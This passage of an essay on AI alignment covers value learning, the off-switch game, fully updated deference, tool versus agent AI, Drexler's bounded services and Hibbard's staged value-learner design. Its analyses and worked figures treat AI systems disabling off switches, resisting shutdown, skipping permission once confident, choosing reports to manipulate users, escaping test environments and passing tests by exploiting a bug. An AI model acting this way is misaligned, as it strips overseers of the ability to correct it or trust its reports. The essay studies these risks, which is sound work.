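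A wrong explanation could have serious consequences. An earlier theorem by Everitt and others considers an agent that knows nothing about the reward function. Whatever policy the agent follows, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward function.

Yet people infer one another's wants all the time, and often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. A common one in machine learning is noisy rationality, the assumption that people usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. It explains some human choices well, but it can mislead an observer when people make the same mistake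 repeatedly. The drone's 95 per cent reliability is another normative assumption. The theorem rules out a value learner that relies only on data and a preference for simplicity, but not one that also has good assumptions about people.

Designers will not find those assumptions by taking a vote. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Asking people directly does not avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour. For example, "I regret buying that" helps an observer only if the observer assumes that regret is a sign of a mistake.

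Another reply is that people can choose their actions to make their goals clear. This is the idea behind assistance games, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows, so the person benefits from teaching the assistant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of these games in which one step is enough to reveal the goal. When several actions are equally good for the task, the person chooses one that distinguishes the goal from the alternatives. For example, a builder might start with a block that only the intended tower needs. An observer who assumes the person is only doing the task learns less from the action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method on a simple block-building task.

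Teaching can help the assistant infer a person's goal much faster, but the assistant has to assume that the person is trying to teach and is reasonably good at it. Someone with the opposite goal who always chose the most misleading signals would send the same ones.

### The off-switch game

People also communicate by stopping a machine. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether an agent that is uncertain about its goal would let people stop it. A robot considering an action has three options. It can take the action without giving anyone the chance to intervene, for example by disabling its off switch. It can announce the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a utility of 0. The robot aims to maximise the person's utility but is uncertain whether the action would raise or lower it.

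Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −10, and the robot thinks that the action is good with probability *p*. If it acts at once, it expects

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

Suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time. A good action then goes ahead with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 10*p* − 0.1 × 10(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 1

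| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Let the overseer decide | Switch itself off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −9 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 0 |

The robot should let the overseer decide when *p* is between 10 and 90 per cent. Above 90 per cent it should act without permission, since it is more likely than the overseer to be right. Higher stakes can raise this threshold. If a bad action is worth −100 and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to about 98.9 per cent.

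If the overseer never makes a mistake, the upper limit disappears. Waiting is then worth 10*p*, which is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for any beliefs the robot might have about the action, as long as the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones. As with the drone's question to its customer, the reason is that the robot gets accurate information from the person's decision without losing anything by waiting. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

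For the more realistic case of a person who makes mistakes, they derived a formula for the robot's incentive to wait. It assumes that the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

incentive = *σ*² × *D* − |*μ*| × *P*(correction)

*D* measures how much more likely the person is, on average, to allow the action as its value rises. *P*(correction) is the probability that the person will overrule what the robot would have done alone. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain about the action and when the person's decisions track the action's value closely. But an agent does not always have a good reason to wait. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

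Later work kept this trade-off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs about the action and any pattern of human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) puts the problem in a form closer to machine learning. The robot never disables the switch when the person is fully rational. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty is not always enough, as in the case of the robot that was 95 per cent confident.

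Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows nothing about people's preferences cannot propose useful actions. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

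### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this as an important limitation, because a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Suppose the robot in the example is 60 per cent confident. Acting at once is worth 2 and waiting for the overseer is worth 5. If it could instead disable the switch and study people until its own error rate was 2 per cent, it would expect

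0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 4 = 5.8

The robot should do this if the study costs less than 0.8. It is still uncertain about its goal, but it now has a better way to become certain than asking its overseer.

Yudkowsky makes the general argument in *Problem of fully updated deference*. The proposal he criticises gives an AI several candidate utility functions and the belief that people's behaviour reveals which is right. When people try to shut it down, it should conclude that they know something it does not and allow the shutdown. But if their behaviour is that informative, the AI can do better by observing them until it has learnt everything they can teach it, and then pursuing the goal itself. After that it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it also has a reason to avoid being shut down while it is still learning.

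Giving the AI uncertainty it can never resolve does not help either. It would average the remaining candidate utility functions and act on the average as if it were a fixed utility function. It would also have no reason to listen to people, since nothing they did could help it identify the right candidate. Yudkowsky adds that the AI would resist any attempt to change the rule it uses to learn its goal, just as an ordinary utility maximiser resists changes to its utility function.

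Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It cares what people want only so that it can choose the colour. It asks them, learns that their favourite is red, kills them and makes red paperclips. The post also includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who worked on the off-switch game and founded a Berkeley research centre that develops assistance games.

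Russell replied that the example assumes its conclusion. An AI can become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers gave every better one a probability of zero. If they left out the exact utility function but included one that would give people 99.9 per cent of the possible utility, people would probably still be much better off than without the AI. He also pointed out that continuing to observe is itself an action, so the robot in the off-switch game would announce that it planned to do so and let people decide, unless it was already certain what they would choose.

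The second part of this reply depends on how reliable people are. If the overseer wrongly stops one harmless action in ten, and the robot is almost sure that observing is harmless, it may prefer to keep observing without permission. The same calculation makes it act alone once it is more than 90 per cent confident.

Russell also defended the approach as progress on the harder problem of describing human values. He compared it to writing a correct algorithm for square roots, which is far easier than finding the square root of an enormous number in your head. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, but he thought nobody yet knew such a rule. Designers would need to switch the AI off only if its rule were faulty, and in that case the AI would still not let them correct it.

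Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two men mainly disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. This could happen without any fault in the AI's reasoning, as with the drone that became almost certain its customer wanted lunch at the office when the customer wanted it in the park. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that a bad assumption about human error can survive any amount of evidence. Russell's answer is strong if designers can be confident that at least one candidate is nearly right and that the evidence will favour it. Uncertainty gives an agent a reason to accept correction while it is still learning from people, but it does not protect people if the learning goes wrong.

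### Experiments with assistance games

Astral Codex Ten also objected on practical grounds that nobody knows how to build uncertainty about human goals into systems trained by modern methods. Russell thought this was true only of systems based on deep learning. He described AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, as an old-fashioned search program. Yudkowsky called its kind of search a hybrid of the two approaches.

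*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) extends AlphaZero to an assistance game. The assistant helps a person build a house in a simple version of Minecraft, in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan. Both receive a reward of 1 when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and −1 for each mistake. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. The assistant uses a neural network to predict rewards and the person's next actions, then searches for actions that would do well given those predictions.

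The researchers tested it in 1,000 games on houses it had not seen in training, with a program that imitated human players in the person's role. They compared it with assistants trained by PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
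| None | 70.8% | 200 | None |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO did badly because it had to learn to predict the plan and to act on its predictions at the same time. Most blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learnt to build almost nothing. In a study with real players, AssistanceZero significantly reduced the number of actions people needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. It also learnt from corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one extra block, it removed the others.

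This is good evidence that an assistant can handle a very large number of candidate goals, but weaker evidence about the failures described above, because the researchers took the training and test houses from the same collection and could score every block. The assistant could move around and place or break blocks, but it had no off switch to disable.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to both learn nearly optimal policies over repeated interactions. The guarantee covers the pair, so it depends on the person's learning as well as the assistant's.

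*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models. Its assistant, REVOIR, decides whether to ask a user what an ambiguous request means. A language model proposes several possible intentions and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to a question, estimates how much better it could act after each one, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks only if the result is better than acting immediately, which is the same comparison the drone made about its customer.

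On a test of household tasks called ADAPT, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. An assistant trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct an answer after receiving it. REVOIR often inferred that asking first would gain nothing. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and they asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

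Language models played the users in both tests. The researchers made the test more realistic by giving REVOIR a different model of the user from the one that produced the answers, but two language models may make the same mistakes about what people mean. REVOIR also chooses among several possible questions by how well it expects to do after the answer. If its model of the user overestimated how reliable answers to leading questions are, it would tend to choose leading questions, for the same reason that the faulty drone forces its customer's phone to say "work".

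## The difference between a tool and an agent

A tool AI works out a plan, displays it and stops, while an agent works out a plan and carries it out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the distinction well known in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He objected that the institute had neglected tools and was encouraging people to build agents, which he thought were more dangerous.

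His example was Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores each one by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best on a map. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky compared the instructions that a tool and an agent would follow:

| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data | The same |
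| 2 | Summarise the result, including the action, its likely effects and other actions that score well | Carry out the action |

Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the summary to be deceptive. He also thought programmers could choose the second step freely whenever the first was a separate part of the program. IBM's Watson, for example, answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also list its candidate answers with a score for each.

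Karnofsky preferred tools because he did not trust untested theories of safe goals. He thought switching on a vastly superhuman agent would have a more than 90 per cent chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument that its utility function was safe. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and a tool would give people feedback before anything happened.

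Karnofsky had worked out much of the idea a year earlier in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed a short program for a "Google Maps AGI", a general-purpose planner that works like the map software. The planner builds a utility function from what the user types, predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed set of data, scores the outcomes, and reports the action whose outcome scores highest.

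Tallinn replied that anyone could turn this program into an agent by adding a trivial "master" program that requests the best action, carries it out and repeats the process. In his example, the master program repeatedly requests the best data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work, and that the tool would be enormously dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user. Whether a planner is a tool therefore depends on how people have connected it to the world, and being a tool doesn't limit what it could do if they connected it differently.

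### Printing AIXI's plan

Karnofsky made the proposal more exact in a comment below Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He imagined that somebody had found an efficient approximation of AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser. The program would first compute the best policy *π*, which gives an action for every possible history:

*π*\* = argmax{*π*} *E*(*r*₁ + … + *r*ₘ | *π*)

An agent would then carry out *π*\*, whereas Karnofsky's program would print it in a readable form and use AIXI's probabilities to answer questions about its effects. The procedures for printing and answering would be fixed and have no utility function, and the program would contain no procedure for carrying out the policy. If the policy looked destructive, people would change the utility function and run the program again. Once a policy looked safe, they would carry it out by other means. They would automate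 more of the process only after it had produced safe policies many times.

A tool that showed people its plan would be a real improvement over switching on AIXI. A plan to maximise reward might include seizing the device that supplies the reward, and people would find this out before it happened.

But a policy is much harder to read than a route, because it needs an action for every sequence of observations that might occur. With 10 possible observations at each step, even a 10-step policy needs 1 action for the first step, 10 for the second, 100 for the third and so on, or 1,111,111,111 in all, so people would have to rely almost entirely on the program's answers to their questions.

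Yudkowsky thought that AIXI could not give those answers. It predicts using an enormous collection of programs, each of which may represent the world differently. One might model atoms, and another something no person has ever thought of. The programs share only the ability to predict the agent's observations, so a question about the policy's effect on a city doesn't refer to anything definite in them. Hibbard faced the same problem when he wanted his agent to find John Smith in a model it had learnt for itself.

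Karnofsky answered that he was using AIXI only to make the discussion precise, and that ordinary software overcomes similar difficulties. His example was Google Maps, which also has limited inputs. He could not have understood its raw calculations, but the map on the screen shows him what he needs to know. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, so it would be hard to say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways to find out.

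Google Maps is an easy case because people designed its data to describe roads and junctions, so the display only has to draw things that the program already represents in human terms. If a system learns its own representations, they have to be translated into human terms, and somebody has to check the translation.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's main argument begins with the planner's need for a criterion for choosing which plans to consider. Karnofsky's program examines every possible action, but no real planner could do this. Yudkowsky uses the Rubik's Cube to show how hard this can be. Anyone can calculate where a sequence of moves leads, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that improved on human solutions to problems like this would have to do original research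 and write its own programs. The plan it displayed would depend on how it searched as well as on its utility function.

The planner also needs a criterion for what to tell the user. Yudkowsky considers several, and each one can go wrong:

| What the system tries to achieve with its report | How this could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's predictions come true | It tells a patient that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide |
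| The plan leads to a good outcome by the system's own measure | It says something false that makes the user act as the system prefers |
| The user is happy | It persuades the user to take drugs |

The next premise is that people cannot work out all the consequences of a plan. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a search through billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may not be able to tell for themselves whether the protein will fold as predicted.

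A summary helps only if it includes the effects that matter. Yudkowsky imagines a plan that frees a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A system that did not know people valued music might leave this out of its summary, and it could never finish listing every effect. The system therefore needs to know a good deal about what people value to write a useful summary, and giving it that knowledge is the problem value learning is meant to solve.

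In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Armstrong imagines asking a tool to "prevent human suffering". The tool finds two plans, one to kill all humans and another to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone could choose correctly between plans described this plainly, but Armstrong warns that a summary might omit a plan's main disadvantage or present the plan as attractively as possible. The essayist Gwern cites this warning in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

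Yudkowsky's last premise is that a planner and an agent are largely alike inside. Both need a model of the world, a way to search for plans and a way to identify the user within the model. He concludes that building a safe tool requires much the same expertise as building a safe agent, and compares denying this to thinking that someone who can optimise orange sales could not optimise banana sales. A tool that never modifies itself would avoid the problems of self-modification, but most of the work would remain.

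The premises do not show that tools are as dangerous as agents, and Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure was certain. The failures in the table happen only if the system chooses its report by the effect the report will have. Let *m* be a report, *a* an action the user might take and *U* the utility of the result. The two ways of choosing are

by the effect of the report: *V*(*m*) = Σ{*a*} *P*(*a* | *m*) × *E*(*U* | *a*)
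by the quality of the plan: *V*(*a*) = *E*(*U* | *a*)

Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the user adopts it and 0 otherwise. A balanced description would persuade the user with probability 0.6 and a one-sided description with probability 0.9. A system using the first formula values the descriptions at 6 and 9, so it gives the one-sided one. A system using the second formula values the plan at 10 whichever description it gives, so it has no reason to mislead the user. Yudkowsky's examples fit the first formula, and Karnofsky's fixed printing procedure fits the second. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could write a fixed procedure that produced useful explanations, since people seem to choose their words by considering what the listener will understand.

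Even if a tool reports honestly, its ranking may favour harmful plans. Suppose it ranks 1,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful, and a reviewer can recognise 95 of the harmful ones. If harm is unrelated to rank, the chance that the top plan is harmful and gets past the reviewer is 5 in 1,000. But harmful plans may score highest because they sacrifice things that the score leaves out. If they fill the first 100 places, a reviewer who works down the list will approve one of the five unrecognised plans before reaching any harmless one, on average at about the seventeenth plan. A sensible reviewer would treat the long run of rejections as evidence that the score was flawed. Review works much better when people use it to correct the tool's criterion, as Karnofsky intended, than when they only use it to filter plans.

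### The four combinations

Whether a system is a value learner depends on what it optimises. Whether it is a tool depends on what it does with the result. Designers can make the two choices separately:

| | Displays its best plan | Carries out its best plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward maximiser** | Karnofsky's version of AIXI, which prints the policy with the highest expected reward | AIXI itself |
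| **Value learner** | A planner that infers where a customer wants lunch and shows the best delivery route | The sandwich drone, which makes the same inference and flies there |

Karnofsky's "Google Maps AGI" is close to the value learner that displays its plan, because it first works out what the user wants. Unlike a value learner as Dewey defines it, it settles on one utility function instead of keeping a probability for each candidate. Google Maps itself fits neither row, since people wrote its scoring rule in advance. Such a rule can serve an agent as well as a tool, for example if a self-driving car followed the same routes.

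A value learner is meant to be less likely to rank a bad plan highest. If it still does, making it a tool is meant to let people reject the plan. In the example where the drone's candidates left out the park, the customer wanted lunch there. The drone will fly to the office if it acts. If it only displays "deliver to the office", the customer can reject the plan, even though the drone's beliefs are just as wrong.

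A tool also avoids part of the problem of fully updated deference. The robot in the off-switch game may stop waiting for permission once it is confident enough. A tool does not calculate whether to wait, because it has no step that carries out the plan, however confident it becomes. This protection fails if the tool chooses its reports for their effects, since it could then act through the person reading them.

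Having to display its plans slows a value learner, because it often learns by acting. Even asking the customer a question is an action. In reply to a related objection, Karnofsky said that a tool should treat its data as fixed and, if more data would help, display what it recommends collecting and why. The drone would then show its question to an operator, who would decide whether to send it. The customer's answer would be just as informative but would arrive later.

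### Why tools may lose to agents

Gwern argues that delays like this will lead people to abandon tools. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take most of the time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision a trading program makes, the program can never become more than twice as fast while that person remains involved.

The same reasoning explains why the pressure grows as AI improves. Suppose a task takes an AI 9 hours and a person then spends 1 hour reviewing the result:

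| Speed of the AI | Total time with review | Total time without review | Speed-up from removing the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 hours | 9 hours | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 0.9 hours | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 hours | 0.09 hours | 12 times |

The person may also stop contributing anything. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the programs and chose among their suggestions. Gwern writes that by around 2007, wins increasingly came from the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Reviewers who rarely find errors also lose the skill and habit of looking for them.

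Gwern adds that people usually want a result rather than advice about how to get it. A driver, for example, wants to reach the destination and would be happy not to drive at all. Regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow the shift from tools to agents, but he expects the pressure for it to continue.

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about each problem and which experiments to run. Suppose a system has to find a customer who is equally likely to be at any of 1,024 addresses. If it can choose its yes-or-no questions, it can rule out half the remaining addresses each time and needs 10 answers. If it receives answers about one address at a time in a fixed order, it needs about 512 on average. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the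 best tool. An agent can choose to only communicate, so it can match a tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

The argument about intelligence is weaker than the argument about cost because it uses "action" very broadly. Gwern counts a neural network focusing on one part of an image as an action. Karnofsky's tool could do that too, since this affects nothing outside the computation. Only gathering new data and running experiments conflict with Karnofsky's definition, and a tool could recommend these and wait for a person to carry them out. In the example, a person would have to relay 10 questions, which would take time, so much of the advantage in intelligence is another form of the advantage in cost. The short proof compares how well the systems can perform but does not cover what happens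 when one of them has the wrong goal.

Gwern argues more convincingly that tools affect the world. People use directions to drive, so a popular route planner changes the traffic it predicts. He mentions Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers can choose between two routes. Each route has a wide road that takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes 1 minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, and each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A shortcut then opens that lets drivers use both narrow roads. A planner that finds the fastest route for each driver will eventually send everyone that way, and each journey will take 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can do better alone, because switching to a wide road would take 85 minutes. The planner has made every journey 15 minutes longer, although it deceived no one and only gave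 directions.

### Drexler's case for bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that very capable AI does not have to be a general agent. He proposes a model he calls comprehensive AI services, in which many systems each perform a particular kind of task, instead of one system pursuing a single goal. Language translation is his example of a service that could become superintelligent and remain safe. One of the services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover any task that people wanted done.

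Drexler's proposal is less strict than Karnofsky's because it allows a service to act. A translation system and a self-driving car both do more than display a plan, but each has a bounded task. Drexler argues that a collection of such systems is not equivalent to a single agent that maximises a utility function, even if each system is rational in its own work. A designer could use one service to propose designs, another to criticise them and a third to predict what people would disapprove of, and none would need a goal for the world as a whole.

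In Drexler's model, AI systems could automate more and more of the research that improves AI, and the improvement could become recursive without a seed AI or any other program rewriting itself. Agents would be among the products of this process, but they would not drive it. Drexler infers that self-modifying agents would lose their usefulness just as they became easier to build, because people would already have services with the same abilities.

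Drexler answers the argument about cost by distinguishing between kinds of human involvement. People who take part in every step of research slow it down, but people who guide and monitor it can work outside the fastest part of the process. Basic AI research also differs from applications that affect the world directly, so developers could let the research run quickly and examine the applications more carefully. He thinks competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, and that effective oversight of design work is valuable because it helps to produce what the client wants.

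He distinguishes between finding the best option and persuading a client to take it, which is the same distinction as in the two formulas above. An advice service can list options with their projected costs, benefits and risks without trying to influence the choice. He admits that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons. A company that sells advice earns more when customers like it, whether or not the designers intended the system to flatter customers.

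Drexler acknowledges that services could help malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build. He also calls for more research on how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in a system of services. Tallinn's master program is a simple case of this risk. Somebody who connected a planning service to a service that carries out plans, and let them run in a loop, would have built an agent out of bounded parts.

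### Tools and agents at the end of 2026

Karnofsky thought in 2012 that people should picture general AI as a tool by default. By the end of 2026, agents are in wide use. Developers give a language model access to a computer, and a fairly simple program runs each command the model writes, returns the result and prompts it for the next one. This is very close to Tallinn's master program. The same model can also answer a question in a chat window and stop, so Karnofsky was right that one planner can work in both ways, though if he expected people to be content with using it as a tool, he was wrong.

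This is good evidence for Gwern's argument about cost. An agent might take 200 steps to finish a programming task. If a person spent 30 seconds approving each step, the approvals would take 100 minutes, which could easily be longer than the work itself. This gives people a strong incentive to approve whole classes of action in advance or stop reading the requests.

The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Language models learnt a great deal by predicting text that people had already written, without acting in the world. This makes Gwern's conclusion about competition less certain. Gwern was also struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents after training only on prediction. This makes tools less reassuring, because a system trained only to predict may still produce the plans of an agent.

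Events have supported part of Drexler's model too. At Anthropic, AI has sped up research mostly by assisting people, which is closer to his account than to a single program that rewrites itself. People have let AI carry out many tasks much more readily than they have let it choose what to work on. But the assistants are general-purpose models that can attempt almost any task on a computer. Their main limits are the instructions and permissions they receive, which are easier to change than the abilities of a system built only to translate.

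People choose agents when speed and convenience matter to them, but the spread of agents does not show that this choice is safe, since a company can profit from an agent for years before a rare failure does serious damage. The agents that got out of their test environments in 2026 could do so because they could run their own commands. A system that only displayed those commands would have needed a person to run them, and many people would have refused. But a tool could still display a program that passes its tests by exploiting a bug, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and a hurried user might accept it.

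Current experience is weaker evidence about whether people could safely review the plans of a system far more capable than they are. Programmers can usually test code, undo a change and try again. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for a plan that can't be handled this way because its first mistake would be irreversible.

The incentives also depend on how often people have to make a decision. Reviewing every step of an ordinary programming task can double the time it takes, but spending a month reviewing the design of a seed AI after a year of work would add only about 8 per cent. A developer who believed a rival was a week behind might still skip the review. Karnofsky expected such a developer to ignore theories of safe goals too, and thought the remedy was security that stopped people from launching unsafe agents.

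## Using a value learner to design a seed AI

Building a seed AI with good goals poses what Hibbard called a chicken-and-egg problem, because people need a powerful AI to learn human values but need to know those values to make such an AI safe. Several proposals try to solve this by using two systems. The first studies the world and the people in it without acting, and people then use what it has learnt to decide what the second should aim at. The first system has the same task as a value learner, but it is a kind of tool because it leaves out the part of Dewey's formula that chooses actions.

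### A first system that only learns

Hibbard's version, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), has two stages. He doubted that people could write down their own values. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes handed a man the photograph he had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they had preferred it. Machine translation had improved once programs learnt from large samples of real language instead of following rules written by linguists, and Hibbard hoped that a program could learn values in the same way.

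The first system takes a finite interaction history *h*₀ and finds the program *q* that best explains it:

*q*₀ = argmax{*q*} *P*(*h*₀ | *q*) × 4^(−ℓ(*q*))

The first factor is the probability that the program would have produced the recorded observations. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 at every step, and the observations were 1, 0, 1, the factor is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The second factor favours short programs.

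Unlike AIXI's calculation, this search always ends. One of the candidates lists the recorded observations in order. If that program is *n* bits long, it scores 4^(−*n*), and any longer program scores less, so the search can stop at *n* bits. The search is still impractical, because a history that takes 1,000 bits to list leaves more than 10³⁰⁰ programs to test.

The history has to include actions, because a system could learn little about how the world responds to an agent just by watching. Hibbard assigns these actions to many human-level "surrogate" agents, each of which talks to one person. The first system records their conversations along with everything else it observes. The surrogates do not communicate with one another, so none can build a model of society. Hibbard assumes that they are safe, which is a large assumption, since somebody would have to build a safe human-level agent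 for every person before the first stage could begin.

### Why closing the history matters

The designers fix the history, *h*₀, before the search starts, so nothing the system reports can change it. Each program's score depends only on that program and *h*₀.

Suppose an accurate model scores 8 on the recorded history and a misleading one scores 5. Suppose also that if people believed the misleading model, their lives would become so regular that it would score 9 on their later behaviour. A system judged on later behaviour would gain by reporting the misleading model. Hibbard's first system is judged on the recorded history, so it reports the accurate one. It also cannot gain by choosing convenient evidence, as in motivated value selection, because all the evidence is collected before it calculates anything.

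Hibbard proved that the first system will report its model accurately and do nothing else, though he admitted that this might look obvious. The history may contain enough information to predict how people will use the report, but the system has no step that makes this prediction.

The proof covers a single run of an ideal procedure. Designers would want to repeat the run with newer data, and by then people would have read the first report and changed their behaviour. Each run would still fit only its own history. But if the designers tried several versions of the system and kept the one with the best record over many runs, they would favour any version whose reports happened to make people more predictable. They would also have to use a trained system in place of the ideal procedure's search, which is impossible to carry out. Turner's argument about reward applies here too, since training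 a system to fit a closed history need not make fitting that history its goal.

### Asking the people in the model

The second system acts, and it gets its utility function from the simulated people in the first system's model. It scores a possible future by having each simulated person rate it from 0 to 1 and then combining the ratings. Because the simulated John Smith can answer questions in ordinary language, the designers do not have to find his health among the model's variables.

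The result depends on when the simulated people give their ratings. The figures in this example are invented:

| Future | Rating by people as they would be in that future | Rating by people as they are at launch |
|---|---|---|
| The system develops better medicines | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| The system alters everyone's brain so that everything pleases them | 0.99 | 0.05 |

If the people of the future give the ratings, we should expect the system to alter their brains to get higher ratings. Hibbard therefore uses two copies of the model. A simulated person from the time of launch explores the simulated future through sights and sounds, and then rates it. Hibbard also fixes the list of people at launch, so that the system cannot raise its score by creating people who are easy to please.

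Before averaging the ratings, Hibbard passes them through a function that rises less steeply as the rating increases, such as (3*x* − *x*²)/2. With this function, raising one person's rating from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 0.26 to the total, while raising another's from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.14, so the system has more reason to help the person who is worse off.

Hibbard did not prove that the second system would be safe, though he argued that it would not cause human extinction, because every sane person gives extinction almost the lowest possible rating. This is reassuring if the model is accurate and the simulated visitor sees what matters. But the visitor sees only a short period at the end of each simulated history, and could tour a pleasant city without learning that its water supply was slowly poisoning everyone.

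Fixing the ratings at launch also means that people born later have no say. Hibbard considered updating the ratings and the list of people from time to time, but the agent might then score higher on its current utility function by preventing the updates. He described the design as "intrusive and manipulative", and thought that any superhuman AI was likely to be both.

### The third stage

A seed AI has to judge changes to itself, and the second system is poorly suited to this. It evaluates an action by calculating each of its own later actions in turn, using the computing power it has. It cannot calculate this way what it would do with ten times as much power, because the calculation would need the larger computer.

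*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* replaces the second system with a "self-modelling agent", which learns from its own record how much value tends to follow each kind of action. Hibbard compares this to chess programs, whose playing strength rises fairly regularly with search depth, so a designer can estimate how well an improved program will play before building it. Suppose successive doublings of the agent's computing power had raised its average utility from 0.50 to 0.56, 0.61 and 0.65. The agent could guess that another doubling would raise it to about 0.68, and compare that gain with the cost of the extra computing power.

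The agent needs experience to make such estimates, so Hibbard splits its life into two stages, the second and third of the overall process. In the second stage, after the first system has produced its model, the designers force upgrades, damage and acts of self-protection on the agent, and it records what happens. The agent doesn't choose whether to improve or protect itself until the third stage.

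The third stage turns the design into a seed AI, but the theorems no longer apply to it. Hibbard's result that an agent will keep its goal assumes that the agent calculates expected utility exactly and that the world affects it only through its observations. Neither is true of a machine with limited resources. He suggested waiting until the estimated errors were small enough, and devoting substantial resources to defending the agent against outside changes. The effects of small upgrades may also be a poor guide to the effects of large ones, and a successful seed AI would soon be making much larger changes than any its designers had forced on it.

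### Showing designers the future a design would choose

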